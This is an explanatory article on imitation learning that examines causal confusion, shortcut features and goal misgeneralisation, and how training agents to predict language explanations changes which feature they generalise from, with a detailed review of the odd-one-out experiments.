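# How language explanations change what imitation-learning agents generalise

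## Why can an agent copy an expert perfectly and still learn the wrong thing?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Each recording, or demonstration, pairs what the expert saw with what the expert did. A robot arm can learn this way from a person who steers it by hand, a driving program from logs of human driving, and a language model from prompts paired with the responses its developers want. Developers don't have to write a reward function, the numerical score used to train agents in reinforcement learning, and the agent needs much less trial and error.

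A demonstration shows what the expert did but not why. An agent may match every recorded action by relying on a feature that happened to accompany the expert's choices, and then go wrong when the two no longer occur together. Several research groups have added sentences that give the reason for an action, then tested whether the agent comes to rely on a different feature.

### One loss, two rules

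The simplest kind of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, treats the task as ordinary supervised prediction: given the observation, predict the expert's action. The agent's policy, written π, assigns a probability to each possible action, and training pushes up the probability of the actions that the expert took. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, describe the objective as the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. Averaged over N demonstrations, that is

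L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

where oᵢ is the observation in demonstration i and aᵢ is the expert's action. A policy that gives every expert action a probability of 1 has a loss of zero, and one that gives each of them a half has a loss of about 0.69. The formula has no term for which part of the observation produced the prediction.

Suppose an expert demonstrates a task a hundred times, each time picking up the only square from four objects on a table, and the square happens to be the only red object every time. A policy that follows the rule "pick the square" and one that follows the rule "pick the red object" would choose the same object in every demonstration. If both give that object a probability of 0.98, both have a loss of about 0.02. The usual safeguard of testing a trained policy on held-back demonstrations does not distinguish them either, because the square is the only red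 object in those too.

Demonstrations like these are confounded, meaning that two or more features predict the expert's action equally well. Statisticians use the word more strictly, for a common cause behind two variables. A deconfounded test makes the features point to different actions. If the table holds a blue square, a red circle and two green triangles, the first policy reaches for the square and the second reaches for the circle. A policy that reaches for a triangle has learned neither rule. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, based part of their odd-one-out experiments on this contrast.

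*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general form of the problem. Two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on the test data. Training may reach either one, depending on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the network's random starting values.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces the term "causal confusion" with an example of two networks trained to clone the same human driving. Network A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but only B drives well on the road. A has learned to brake only when the light is on, so it uses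 an effect of braking as though it were the cause.

In the first version of their paper, from May 2019, de Haan and colleagues define causal confusion as the failure of cloned policies "by misidentifying the causes of expert actions". The published version uses the term "causal misidentification" instead but keeps the old title, and "causal confusion" became the usual name.

The cars are an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also measured the effect in standard control tasks and video games. They added the agent's previous action to what it could observe, which in the Atari games meant showing a small number in the corner of the screen. They then trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the addition. The networks that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or failed outright, even though they had more information.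 In the first version of the paper, the reward in Pong was 15.0 without the number and −4.0 with it; in the driving game UpNDown, it was 80.9 without and 24.8 with. The Pong network that saw the number had the *lower* error on held-out demonstrations, so choosing between the two networks on that measure would have meant choosing the worse player.

de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's driving study, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out expert actions better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When the two policies drove, the one with the extra input covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice the collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

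More information can hurt an imitator if it includes traces of the last action. An expert who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago, so such a trace predicts the expert's next action very well. But once the imitator drives, the trace comes from its own actions, so if it hasn't started braking, the trace gives it no cue to start.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that cloned agents fail in this way but disagree about the cause. In their view, the learner in these experiments can observe every relevant variable, so no causal information is hidden from it. They blame covariate shift: the agent's own mistakes carry it into situations that the demonstrations seldom cover, where it makes more mistakes. An error rate of ε per step can therefore grow to a total of order T²ε over T steps. They point out that cloning recovers the expert's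 policy if the learner observes everything, has unlimited data and sees every kind of situation in the demonstrations. They also repeated experiments in which cloning had reportedly performed poorly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and got reasonable results using stronger optimisation and different types of model.

This is a serious objection to the 2019 experiments as evidence for a separate causal problem. It is much weaker against the example of the expert at the table, where the third condition fails because no demonstration contains a red circle or a blue square. Researchers have not settled on a name for the problem. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) lists "feedback-driven covariate shift" and "the copycat problem" among the names for its variations. The second name comes from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), which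 deals with policies that repeat their previous action. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) still call this family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

### When more demonstrations help

The brake light differs importantly from the red square, which is a perfect predictor. At the start of every stop, the driver presses the pedal while the light is still off, so each stop provides a little evidence against the rule "brake when the light is on". No demonstration provides evidence against a rule based on the red square.

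Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, provide the arithmetic. They model a learner as something that looks for the shortest total description of its data. A rule p then has two costs: the bits needed to write down the rule itself, L(p), and the extra bits needed to correct its predictions, D(p) for each example. With N examples the total is

L(p) + N · D(p)

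A shortcut is cheap to write down but needs more corrections. The learner should therefore move from the shortcut to the true cause once N exceeds

(L_cause − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_cause)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down than the shortcut. If the shortcut wastes a tenth of a bit per example, the learner switches to the true rule after 10,000 examples. If it wastes a hundredth of a bit, the switch takes 100,000. If the correlation is perfect, the shortcut wastes nothing, and the learner keeps it however many demonstrations of the same kind it sees.

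Real networks are not ideal compressors, but on an image task with adjustable shortcuts, Marty and colleagues found that networks changed features along the path the theory predicts. They also describe how more data can eventually pull a learner towards an intricate but unreliable cue, if that cue predicts the training data slightly better than the true cause does. More data of the same kind therefore corrects a learner's reliance on a partly correlated cue only when the true cause is the better predictor.

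*CUPID* (2025), a paper about finding harmful demonstrations, gives an example of a partial correlation. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways or upright depending on whether another book lay on top, and each motion occurred more often with one background colour. When the background was the one more common with sideways pulls, the robot often pulled sideways when it should not have, and succeeded in 44% of trials, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). The data already contained counterexamples, but too few, and rebalancing the existing demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%.

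When an irrelevant cue is perfectly correlated with the expert's actions, someone has to collect demonstrations that break the correlation. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a robot on one task filmed from one camera position and a second task filmed from another. When they swapped the cameras, the robot tended to ignore its instruction and do the task it had learned from that camera position, with a success rate of 0.2. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. Success rose to 0.75, even though the new data never showed the original tasks from the swapped cameras, because camera position no longer predicted the action. In a simulated version, they increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10, but success in the swapped test fell to zero because the tasks shared no positions, so camera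 position still predicted the task.

Guo and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a small add-on network corrects the actions of a larger robot policy. The add-on is trained to predict the human operator's action minus the larger policy's action. If it also receives the larger policy's action as an input, it can copy that input with the sign flipped and then has to learn the operator's entire action from scratch, which defeats the purpose of a correction. They prove that this shortcut is an exact solution of the training problem, so more data cannot remove it, and they therefore remove the input.

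### The pull towards easy features

When "square" and "red" fit the training data equally well, the loss doesn't determine which one the agent learns, but the outcome is far from random. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures in which two features predicted the label equally well. The trained networks represented colour much more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. This order matched how easily a linear readout could extract each feature from the untrained network. In some cases, an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

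A network can rely almost entirely on the easier of two features that both predict the answer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the answer. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit and did not change when the photograph was swapped for another. Larger networks and several standard training remedies did not change this. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points to two causes of easy features dominating a network's internal representations: networks learn hard features later, and hard features can be represented in more ways.

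Researchers call an easy feature a shortcut when it stands in for the intended rule and fails once conditions change. The agent's bias towards easy features doesn't depend on the expert's reasons. If the expert at the table had been choosing by colour, the same bias would have produced the right policy. A good result in a deconfounded test therefore means little unless the expert relied on a hard feature.

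### Failing competently

An agent can fail a test because it can no longer act sensibly, or because it skilfully pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent, trained by reinforcement learning to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the correct order, so following it was a good way to earn reward. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map. When they left the view alone and gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered around the obstacles, but it followed the partner and was penalised repeatedly.

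They call the second failure goal misgeneralisation, and it led to a much worse score than the first. An agent that stands still or moves at random in this game usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas one that follows the bad partner ends with a very negative score. The reward signal had been correct throughout training. "Goal" here means a pattern in behaviour, as their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

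Success rate alone cannot distinguish these failures. An arm that drops the blue square and an arm that delivers the red circle both score zero, but the first needs practice at grasping and the second has learned the wrong rule. A test of whether explanations change *what* an agent generalises must therefore record which object the agent chose as well as whether it succeeded.

### What counts as an explanation

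Some remedies use no language. Bica and colleagues train on demonstrations from varied environments to isolate what stays constant across them. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues intervene on the system's starting state to work out which features to mask, in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023). Other researchers record the expert's gaze and train the agent to attend to the same parts of the scene.

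Some language can also supply what the recorded actions leave out. Lampinen and colleagues define an explanation as language that indicates "a relationship between a situation, the agent's behavior, and abstract task structure". In their example, an agent that has just switched on an oven is told that "turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking". The sentence connects the action to its effect and the effect to a purpose. "The oven is silver" may also be true, but it isn't an explanation unless the colour matters to the task.

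An instruction such as "pick up the square" tells the agent what to do before it acts, and the agent can obey it without learning why anyone would want the square. An explanation accompanies an action and gives the reason for it, as in "this was the right one, because it is the only square." An agent trained on explanations may not need them afterwards, whereas one that depends on instructions needs a new one for every task.

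Explanation is harder to separate from description. "A red square, near the left edge" is a plain description, and it doesn't help the agent choose between the two rules. But people tend to mention what matters when they describe things, and Lampinen and colleagues count a description as an explanation when it picks out the properties relevant to the task. They concede that the boundaries are vague. Under their broad definition, a benefit could come from the stated reason or merely from naming the right feature. For example, labelling every object the expert picked up "square" would give no reason, but it would still supply the one piece of information that the hundred demonstrations lack.

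## How can a sentence change which feature an agent relies on?

A sentence such as "this was the right one, because it is the only square" can affect an agent only if it changes what the agent has to output during training, what it receives, or the state it starts from. Researchers have used language in five ways: as a target to predict, an extra input, a filter on the observation, part of the response that the agent imitates, or a set of documents given to a model before any demonstrations. Whether the agent still needs language after training matters in practice, because there will rarely be anyone available to explain each choice.

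### Five routes into training

In auxiliary prediction, the agent learns to output the explanation alongside its action. Because the two tasks share an internal representation, learning one can affect the other. Developers can remove the explanation output after training, so the agent needs no language at test time.

An explanation can also be an input, alongside the camera image. The agent then usually needs an explanation at test time too, and it may learn to ignore the words if the image alone predicts the action. Guo and colleagues point to a related weakness in vision-language-action models, which are pretrained vision-language models fine-tuned to control robots. These models are largely insensitive to changes in their instructions, and one suggested cause is that the dense visual input overrides the sparse text. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale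 and colleagues (2025) left the words out of some training examples, so the policy also learned to act from the image alone and could be tested without them.

Language can act as a filter that determines which parts of the observation the agent learns from. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) pass a person's remarks to an existing model that finds the mentioned objects in the camera image. They black out everything except these objects and any that the person has tagged with physical markers, then train the policy on what remains. Another network then learns to compute the same features from the full image, so the robot no longer needs the masks or the language.

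If the explanation is part of the demonstrated response, the agent imitates the words as well as the action. When the explanation comes first, the agent can use it to choose what to do. Nobody has to supply language at test time, but the agent needs time to generate it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a robot policy that wrote out its reasoning first took about one action per second, compared with three or four for a policy that acted directly. When the explanation comes after the answer, as in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022), it works much like auxiliary prediction. The explanation can't influence the answer at test time, and developers can stop the model once it has answered.

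An agent can also train on documents about the expert's reasons before it trains on the demonstrations. For a language model, this is called midtraining, which is further training on ordinary documents between pretraining and fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The documents aren't paired with particular actions, and the model doesn't need them at test time, so they can affect its behaviour only by changing its parameters. If two rules fit the demonstrations equally well, fine-tuning may settle on the one closer to what the model has already learned.

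### One encoder, two heads

Auxiliary prediction has the simplest mathematics. In 2023, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues combined it with behavioural cloning in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. In their agent, an image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and a memory combines that list with what the agent saw earlier. The result goes to two output networks, called heads. The action head is a single linear layer that scores the possible actions, and the explanation head is a small recurrent network that produces the sentence word by word. Both heads share the image encoder and memory, which are together called "the encoder" here.

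The total loss is

L = L_action + λ · L_explanation

L_action is the imitation loss from before. L_explanation is the same kind of loss for the words of the explanation, and λ sets its weight. In tasks where the agent had to run small experiments, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues set λ to 0.1 to bring the two losses to a similar size, and found that a smaller value slightly impaired learning.

Training repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers L. If θ stands for the encoder's parameters, the gradient that guides their adjustment is

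∂L/∂θ = ∂L_action/∂θ + λ · ∂L_explanation/∂θ

The action head's parameters affect only L_action, so the explanation doesn't contribute to their gradient. The encoder's parameters affect both losses, so errors in predicting the explanation's words change the encoder until its output contains the information needed to predict those words correctly. The action head uses the same output, so it now has different information.

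No part of the loss rewards the policy for acting in line with the explanation. An agent could say "square" and reach for the red circle without any penalty from L_explanation, so the explanation can influence behaviour only through the encoder. Lampinen and colleagues' 2022 agents had the same layout but learned actions from rewards. The researchers stress that they neither supervised behaviour through the explanations nor told the agents how to use them.

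### A worked example

Suppose each scene contains four objects, three of them identical. The expert always picks the fourth, which differs from the others in both shape and colour. It may be a square, circle or triangle in red, blue or green, with all nine combinations equally common. The explanation is a single word naming the chosen object's shape.

If an encoder keeps only colour, the action head can still find the odd object every time, so the imitation loss can be 0. But colour gives no information about the shape, so the explanation head can do no better than give each of the three words a probability of one third, for a loss of −ln(1/3) = ln 3, or about 1.10. If the encoder keeps only shape, both heads can be right every time.

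| What the encoder keeps | Imitation loss | Explanation loss | Total with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Shape only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape and colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With demonstrations alone, all three encoders would be equally good. The explanation loss rules out the one that keeps only colour. In an agent with that encoder, the imitation loss is already at its minimum, so the whole gradient comes from the missing word and pushes the encoder to represent shape.

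*An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the general principle that auxiliary tasks make a model prefer "hypotheses that explain more than one task". In this example, colour and shape both explain the expert's choices, but only shape also explains the words.

### The named feature has to vary

The object with the odd shape is always the object with the odd colour, so the demonstrations can't show which kind of oddness matters. The example works because knowing that the object is red still doesn't reveal whether it is a square. Lampinen and colleagues note in a footnote to the 2022 paper that uniqueness was always confounded in their training episodes, but the particular colours and shapes recombined from one episode to the next. Their two-dimensional world had 19 colours, 11 shapes and 6 textures. If the shapes were equally common, an encoder that kept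 only colour would have a loss of at least ln 11, about 2.40, on the word for the shape.

Now suppose that every odd square is red, every odd circle blue and every odd triangle green. An encoder that keeps only colour can then supply the right word every time, such as "square" for red. Its explanation loss falls from 1.10 to 0, so the explanations no longer favour shape over colour.

When one feature partly predicts the other, the pressure depends on how well it does so. The lowest explanation loss an encoder can reach is the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains about the words given what the encoder keeps. If each colour goes with its usual shape 90% of the time and with each of the other two 5% of the time, an encoder that keeps only colour can reach a loss of about 0.39 nats. The explanation still favours shape, but only roughly a third as strongly as it would if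 colour didn't predict shape at all.

The earlier example, in which the expert picked a red square a hundred times, is even harder. An agent that starts with no knowledge of language would learn nothing from the label "square", because the label never changes and so the explanation head can learn to output it without using the image.

The variation can also come from outside the demonstrations. Pictures of blue squares and red circles, labelled by shape but with no action attached, would give the word "square" a meaning separate from colour. Pretraining can have the same effect. The image-finding model that Dai and colleagues use already connects words to objects, so it can pick out a mentioned cup even if the cup has stood beside the same bowl in every demonstration. But it can't separate an object's shape from its colour, because a mask that keeps the red square keeps both.

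The same condition applies when Dai and colleagues replace the mask with a network that learns from full images. If the cup is always beside the bowl in those images too, the network could infer the cup's position from the bowl. Their method can also use extra images of new arrangements, with the relevant objects identified but no demonstrated actions. They add these images mainly to help the features carry over to new scenes, but the images also prevent this shortcut if the positions of the cup and the bowl vary independently in them.

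### Why the policy may still use colour

The last row of the table is a problem for the whole approach, because an encoder that keeps both shape and colour has zero loss, and the action head can then use either. Dai and colleagues show that the same problem arises in a linear policy. If W* holds the true weights and the inputs are correlated, other weights W* + V produce exactly the same actions on all the training data, because V times any training input is zero. Once the correlation changes, that product is no longer zero and the actions differ. Explanations can make the encoder keep shape, but the loss doesn't make the action head use it or the encoder discard colour.

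Changing λ doesn't solve this, because an explanation loss of zero stays zero at any λ, so the same solutions remain available. A larger λ can affect which of them training reaches, for instance by getting the encoder to represent shape sooner.

Whether the encoder represents shape before or after the agent learns to rely on colour could matter a great deal. Suppose the agent learns to find the odd object by colour within the first few thousand updates. The imitation loss is then close to zero, and so is the gradient on the action head. When the encoder later begins to represent shape, very little moves the action head away from colour. If the encoder represents shape first, the action head can use it from the start. In the 2022 experiments, the agents became good at predicting the language well before they mastered the task. But those agents learned actions from rewards, which is slow. An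 imitator receives the correct action at every step and might learn an easy colour rule sooner.

This problem may explain a result from Chen and colleagues, who trained a robot policy on text and actions together, with half of each batch mapping images to text and the other half images to actions. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, this improved performance by only 1.9% over training on actions alone, while training on the text first and the actions afterwards improved it by 5.4%. They suspect that joint training let the model predict text and actions with largely separate parameters, and that by the time the text had produced useful features, the action predictions already depended on worse ones.

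The suspicion is reasonable, but they didn't examine the learning process. Their text also included plans, object positions and movements, so only part of it counts as explanation in the sense used here. Their tests moved objects and added distracting ones, but were not deconfounded tests.

### A pull towards shared features

So why should the action head ever switch to the feature that the explanation names? Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, offer an answer for simple networks. Among the solutions that fit the training data perfectly, they study the one with the smallest weights overall, as an approximation to what training finds when it starts from small values. For a linear network that learns two tasks at once, this solution minimises

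2 · Σ √(a² + m²)

where the sum runs over the features, a is a feature's weight in the auxiliary task and m is its weight in the main task. The square root makes it cheaper to use one feature twice than to use two features once each.

In a much simplified version of the calculation for the shape and colour example, the explanation task requires shape, with a weight of 1. If the action task also uses shape, the total penalty is 2√(1 + 1), or about 2.83. If it uses colour instead, the penalty is 2(1 + 1) = 4, so the network should rely on shape. Without the explanation task, the penalty would be 2 for either feature, and neither would be favoured.

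But colour is often the easier feature, which in this model means that it has a stronger signal and needs a smaller weight. Suppose the colour signal is twice as strong as the shape signal. Without explanations, the solution with the smallest weights relies on colour alone. With explanations, it is a mixture in which shape contributes about 58% of the chosen object's score and colour about 42%, so the policy would still pick the object with the odd shape in a deconfounded test. If the colour signal is three times as strong, shape contributes only about 35%, and the policy goes back to choosing by colour even though it can name every shape correctly.

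These signal strengths are invented, and real agents are not linear networks. But the calculation shows how explanations could move a policy towards relying on the named feature, without guaranteeing that it will. It also suggests that explanations are least effective when the unwanted feature is much easier to learn than the intended one, which is when people most want them to work.

Lippl and Lindsey find that training order matters in theory too. In their linear networks, learning the auxiliary task first usually creates a stronger bias towards reusing its features than learning both tasks together. This gives some support for putting explanations or documents before the demonstrations. The results are more mixed in networks with a nonlinear hidden layer, where learning the auxiliary task first helped more when the two tasks used similar but not identical features, but joint training did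 better with few examples when the features were identical.

Another experiment used larger image networks, with two categories of picture as the main task and 98 others as the auxiliary task. Training on both tasks together improved accuracy in a convolutional network but had no similar benefit in a vision transformer, a different type of image model. This tests the theory only indirectly, because the experiment measured accuracy and not which of two confounded features the network used.

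Ross and colleagues looked more directly at which cue a model uses. They trained six language models, with 140 million to 774 million parameters, to answer a question and then give a human-written reason, and compared them with models trained on the answers alone. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, the second sentence usually followed from the first when the two shared most of their words, so a model could often answer correctly just by checking the overlap. The researchers then tested the models on examples where such shortcuts give the wrong answer.

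Learning to give good reasons changed what these models relied on, but not always for the better. With small training sets, models from two of the three families relied less on shortcuts when they had learned to give reasons. With larger sets, most of the models did worse on some of the shortcut tests than models trained without reasons. The third family, T5, did worse on one of these tests at every training size, although the larger T5 model improved on another measure when it had more data.

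## What happened when the demonstrations fitted several rules equally well?

The shortcuts that Ross and colleagues studied sometimes gave the wrong answer in the training data, so even without the reasons, their models had some evidence against those shortcuts. In a stricter test, every training example fits every candidate rule, and only the explanations favour one rule over another. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, first ran this test with agents that learned from rewards, in work posted in December 2021 and published in 2022. In May 2023 they reported repeating it with agents that learned only by copying an expert.

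### The odd-one-out task

Psychologists have long used puzzles in which a person must pick the object that is unlike the others. In 2022, Lampinen and colleagues turned the puzzle into a simple video game. The agent is in a nine-by-nine-tile room with four objects. It sees the room as a small image, moves one tile at a time and chooses an object by walking onto it. It earns a reward of 1 for choosing the odd one out and nothing for choosing any other object.

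In the standard version, the odd object is unique in a single feature, which may be its colour, shape, texture or position in the room. It might be the only green object, for example, while the shapes and textures come in pairs, so the agent has to compare all four objects to find it. Agents that learned to predict explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents trained without them. Without explanations, the agents learned to use position, partly learned to use colour, and never learned to use shape or texture well.

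The confounded version makes the target odd in colour, shape and texture all at once. The deconfounded test then gives each kind of oddness to a different object, as in this example:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: target | green | triangle | striped |
| Training: each of the other three | red | square | solid |
| Test: odd colour | green | square | solid |
| Test: odd shape | red | triangle | solid |
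| Test: odd texture | red | square | striped |
| Test: nothing odd | red | square | solid |

The colours, shapes and textures change between episodes. All four objects are in the same kind of place, such as the corners, so their position provides no clue.

The test has no right answer, because nothing in training made one kind of oddness matter more than another. It measures only which of the three odd objects the agent chooses. An agent that chose among them at random would pick each one a third of the time.

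### Agents that learned from rewards

The 2022 agents had a convolutional network to process the image and a transformer to combine it with what they had seen earlier. Separate heads chose the action, estimated future reward, reconstructed the image and produced the explanation. During training, the agents had to predict a short description whenever they stood next to an object, and a reason after making a choice, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The test involved no explanations.

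Lampinen and colleagues trained agents in four conditions, with three training runs in each. One group had no explanations, and each of the other three had explanations that mentioned only one feature, either colour, shape or texture. The table gives the percentage of choices in the deconfounded test, averaged over the last 1% of training. For the agents with explanations, the published figures cover only the feature that the explanations named.

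| Explanations in training | Chose odd colour | Chose odd shape | Chose odd texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 24.2 | 15.4 |
| Colour only | 95.5 | – | – |
| Shape only | – | 87.5 | – |
| Texture only | – | – | 86.2 |

Agents without explanations favoured colour, the easiest of the three features, but not overwhelmingly. The standard deviation for colour was only 2.6 percentage points across the three runs, so each agent must have divided its choices between the objects instead of following a single rule. Explanations made the choices much more consistent. They had the largest effect on texture, raising the share of choices that followed it from 15.4% to 86.2%.

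The theory described earlier leaves a gap, because an encoder can represent shape well while the policy still chooses by colour. Training with explanations did not lead to that outcome in this task. The agents without explanations also had to reconstruct the image, which favoured encoders that preserved shape and texture as well as colour, but these agents still chose mainly by colour. So it probably wasn't enough for the encoder to hold the information. Predicting a word for the shape seems to have made shape easier for the policy to use, or available sooner, though the experiment can't show which.

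The agents may still have been somewhat biased towards colour. They followed explanations about shape and texture 8 or 9 percentage points less often than explanations about colour. Without a breakdown of the choices that didn't follow the explanation, it isn't clear whether the agents were reverting to colour or just making mistakes.

### Agents that only copied an expert

The three wrong objects in each training scene were identical, and the right one was odd in every way, so no choice the 2022 agents made could show which kind of oddness earned the reward. They therefore had no more information about the rule than an imitator would have had, even though agents that learn from rewards can often separate a cause from a coincidence by trying things out.

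An imitator might settle on an easy colour rule before explanations have much effect. In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether explanations would still work.

Their expert was a hand-written program that walks towards the middle of the room until the objects come into view, then heads for its target, using simple rules to get around obstacles. They had written it for a harder version of the task, in which the agent first runs experiments to find out which feature matters, and reused it here. In the confounded scenes, it would only have had to find the odd object and walk to it.

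The agents learned by behavioural cloning alone, with no reward. The researchers generated more episodes than the agents could get through in training, so no agent saw the same episode twice. This rules out memorising particular scenes, but every new episode was confounded in the same way.

The network had only action and explanation heads and did not reconstruct images. The imitators are therefore a slightly cleaner test of the explanations, because no other auxiliary task shaped the encoder.

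The imitators also followed their explanations. Those that had learned to predict explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the odd shape, and the same was true for the other two features. Lampinen and colleagues plot the choices over about 150,000 training updates but give no table of values. They write that the agents "generalize consistently" according to the explanations, and later that explanations can let passive learners generalise "nearly perfectly" from perfectly confounded data. They don't state how many training runs this experiment used, but their other imitation experiments in the odd-one-out game used three per condition.

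### The missing comparison

The 2023 graph has three lines, for agents trained with explanations about colour, shape and texture, but none for imitators trained without explanations. Lampinen and colleagues trained such imitators on the version of the task with experiments, so those results don't show what an imitator would do by default in the deconfounded test.

The three lines are still evidence that explanations affected the agents' preferences. The agents had the same design, expert and kind of demonstrations, and differed only in what they had to explain. If explanations had no effect, all three groups should have had the same preferences, which could not favour colour, shape and texture at once.

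We can also calculate a minimum size for the effect. An agent without explanations makes one choice per test, so the percentages for the three odd objects can't add up to more than 100, and their average can't exceed 33.3. If the imitators chose the explained feature, hypothetically, 90% of the time, the explanations must have raised the average by at least 56.7 percentage points, whatever the default preferences were.

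The 2022 results include the missing group, so we can use them to check this reasoning. The agents with explanations chose the explained feature 89.7% of the time on average, which implies an effect of at least 56.4 percentage points. The measured effect was 58.1 points.

The comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from each feature. Imitators might choose by colour 95% of the time without explanations, in which case explanations about colour would add almost nothing, and those about shape and texture would account for nearly all of the effect. Or imitators might have a weaker bias towards colour than the 2022 agents did, which would make shape and texture easier to teach. Measuring how strong a bias explanations can overcome in an imitator would require the missing group, imitators trained without explanations.

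### Three training runs

The small number of runs is another weakness, because the same training can produce agents with different preferences. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) shows how much this can matter, using more than 1,000 agents trained in a simple maze. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. They differed only in the random seed, which set each network's starting values and the mazes it trained on. The agents then had to choose between a yellow gem and a line of a different colour.

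When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem, so they seemed to have learned colour rather than shape. When the line was green, many preferred it, while others still went for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute most of this to how a screen represents yellow, as red and green light together. An agent that had learned to find the line through the green channel would head for a green line, which looks like a preference for shape but is based on colour. The choice of channel was arbitrary and could change between runs. In another set of 512 agents, they found some that behaved unlike any other.

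Chance is still a poor explanation for the odd-one-out results. In the 2022 study, nine agents were trained with explanations, three for each feature, and results varied so little between runs that all nine must have strongly preferred the explained feature. If explanations had no effect and each agent settled on one feature at random, the probability of all nine matching would be at most (1/3)⁹, or about 1 in 20,000, which assumes that all three features were equally likely.

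Nine runs are too few to estimate precisely how often explanations fail. Although all nine succeeded, the failure rate could be as high as 28% at the usual 95% confidence level. The default preferences are also uncertain, with standard deviations of 7.6 points for shape and 6.7 for texture across the three runs without explanations.

### A language of a few dozen words

A program wrote all the explanations in both studies. It had access to the features of every object, made no mistakes and always used the same few sentence patterns. In slides for a July 2023 talk, Lampinen shows what agents in the three conditions might be told after the same wrong choice: "Incorrect, other objects are purple", or the same sentence with "triangles" or "solid" in place of "purple". In the 2022 game, an agent in the shape condition needed only 11 words for the shapes, plus the few words around them.

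The imitators probably had even less variety, because an expert that almost always chooses correctly rarely makes a mistake for the program to explain. They would have seen few sentences beginning with "Incorrect".

The imitators received a great many explanations. With 32 recorded segments in each of 150,000 updates, an imitator would have trained on 4.8 million segments of up to 50 steps each. No human annotator could supply explanations on that scale, and people would also vary their wording, forget to mention the feature that mattered, and sometimes get it wrong.

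The agents needed this repetition because they started with no knowledge of language and had to learn the words and the task together. Lampinen and colleagues contrast them with people, who can learn from a single explanation because they already know what the words mean. For the agents, "triangle" was just an output to produce for some images and not for others. If the program had swapped "triangle" and "square" throughout training, it would have pushed the agents just as strongly to represent shape.

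The studies provide good evidence that predicting a feature's name can change which feature an agent acts on, but much weaker evidence about the effect of giving reasons. The explanations combined simple descriptions with statements about why a choice was right, and both always concerned the same feature, so either could have produced the effect in the deconfounded test. Later parts of the same research compare kinds of explanation on other versions of the task.

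### What a mistaken explanation would do

In both studies, the researchers could use explanations to make agents prefer any feature the researchers chose, including texture, which the 2022 agents chose least often without explanations. This is usually presented as a success, but it also means that a mistaken explanation should steer an agent as effectively as a correct one.

Suppose an expert picks objects because of their shape, but an annotator watching the confounded demonstrations wrongly believes that colour is the reason and writes "correct because it is uniquely green". The object is uniquely green, but that is not why the expert chose it. Because the recordings don't show the expert's actual reason, the training data are identical to those in the colour condition. The agent will therefore learn to choose by colour, as agents in that condition did.

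Neither study describes this as a test of mistaken explanations, but no further experiment is needed for this kind of mistake. The 2022 figures also show that an agent given such explanations would probably do worse than one given none. If the expert cares about colour, an agent without explanations makes the intended choice 55.4% of the time. An agent whose explanations wrongly name shape chooses by shape 87.5% of the time, so it can make the intended choice in at most 12.5% of tests. If the expert cares about texture and the explanations name colour, the rate of intended choices falls from 15.4% to at most 4.5%.

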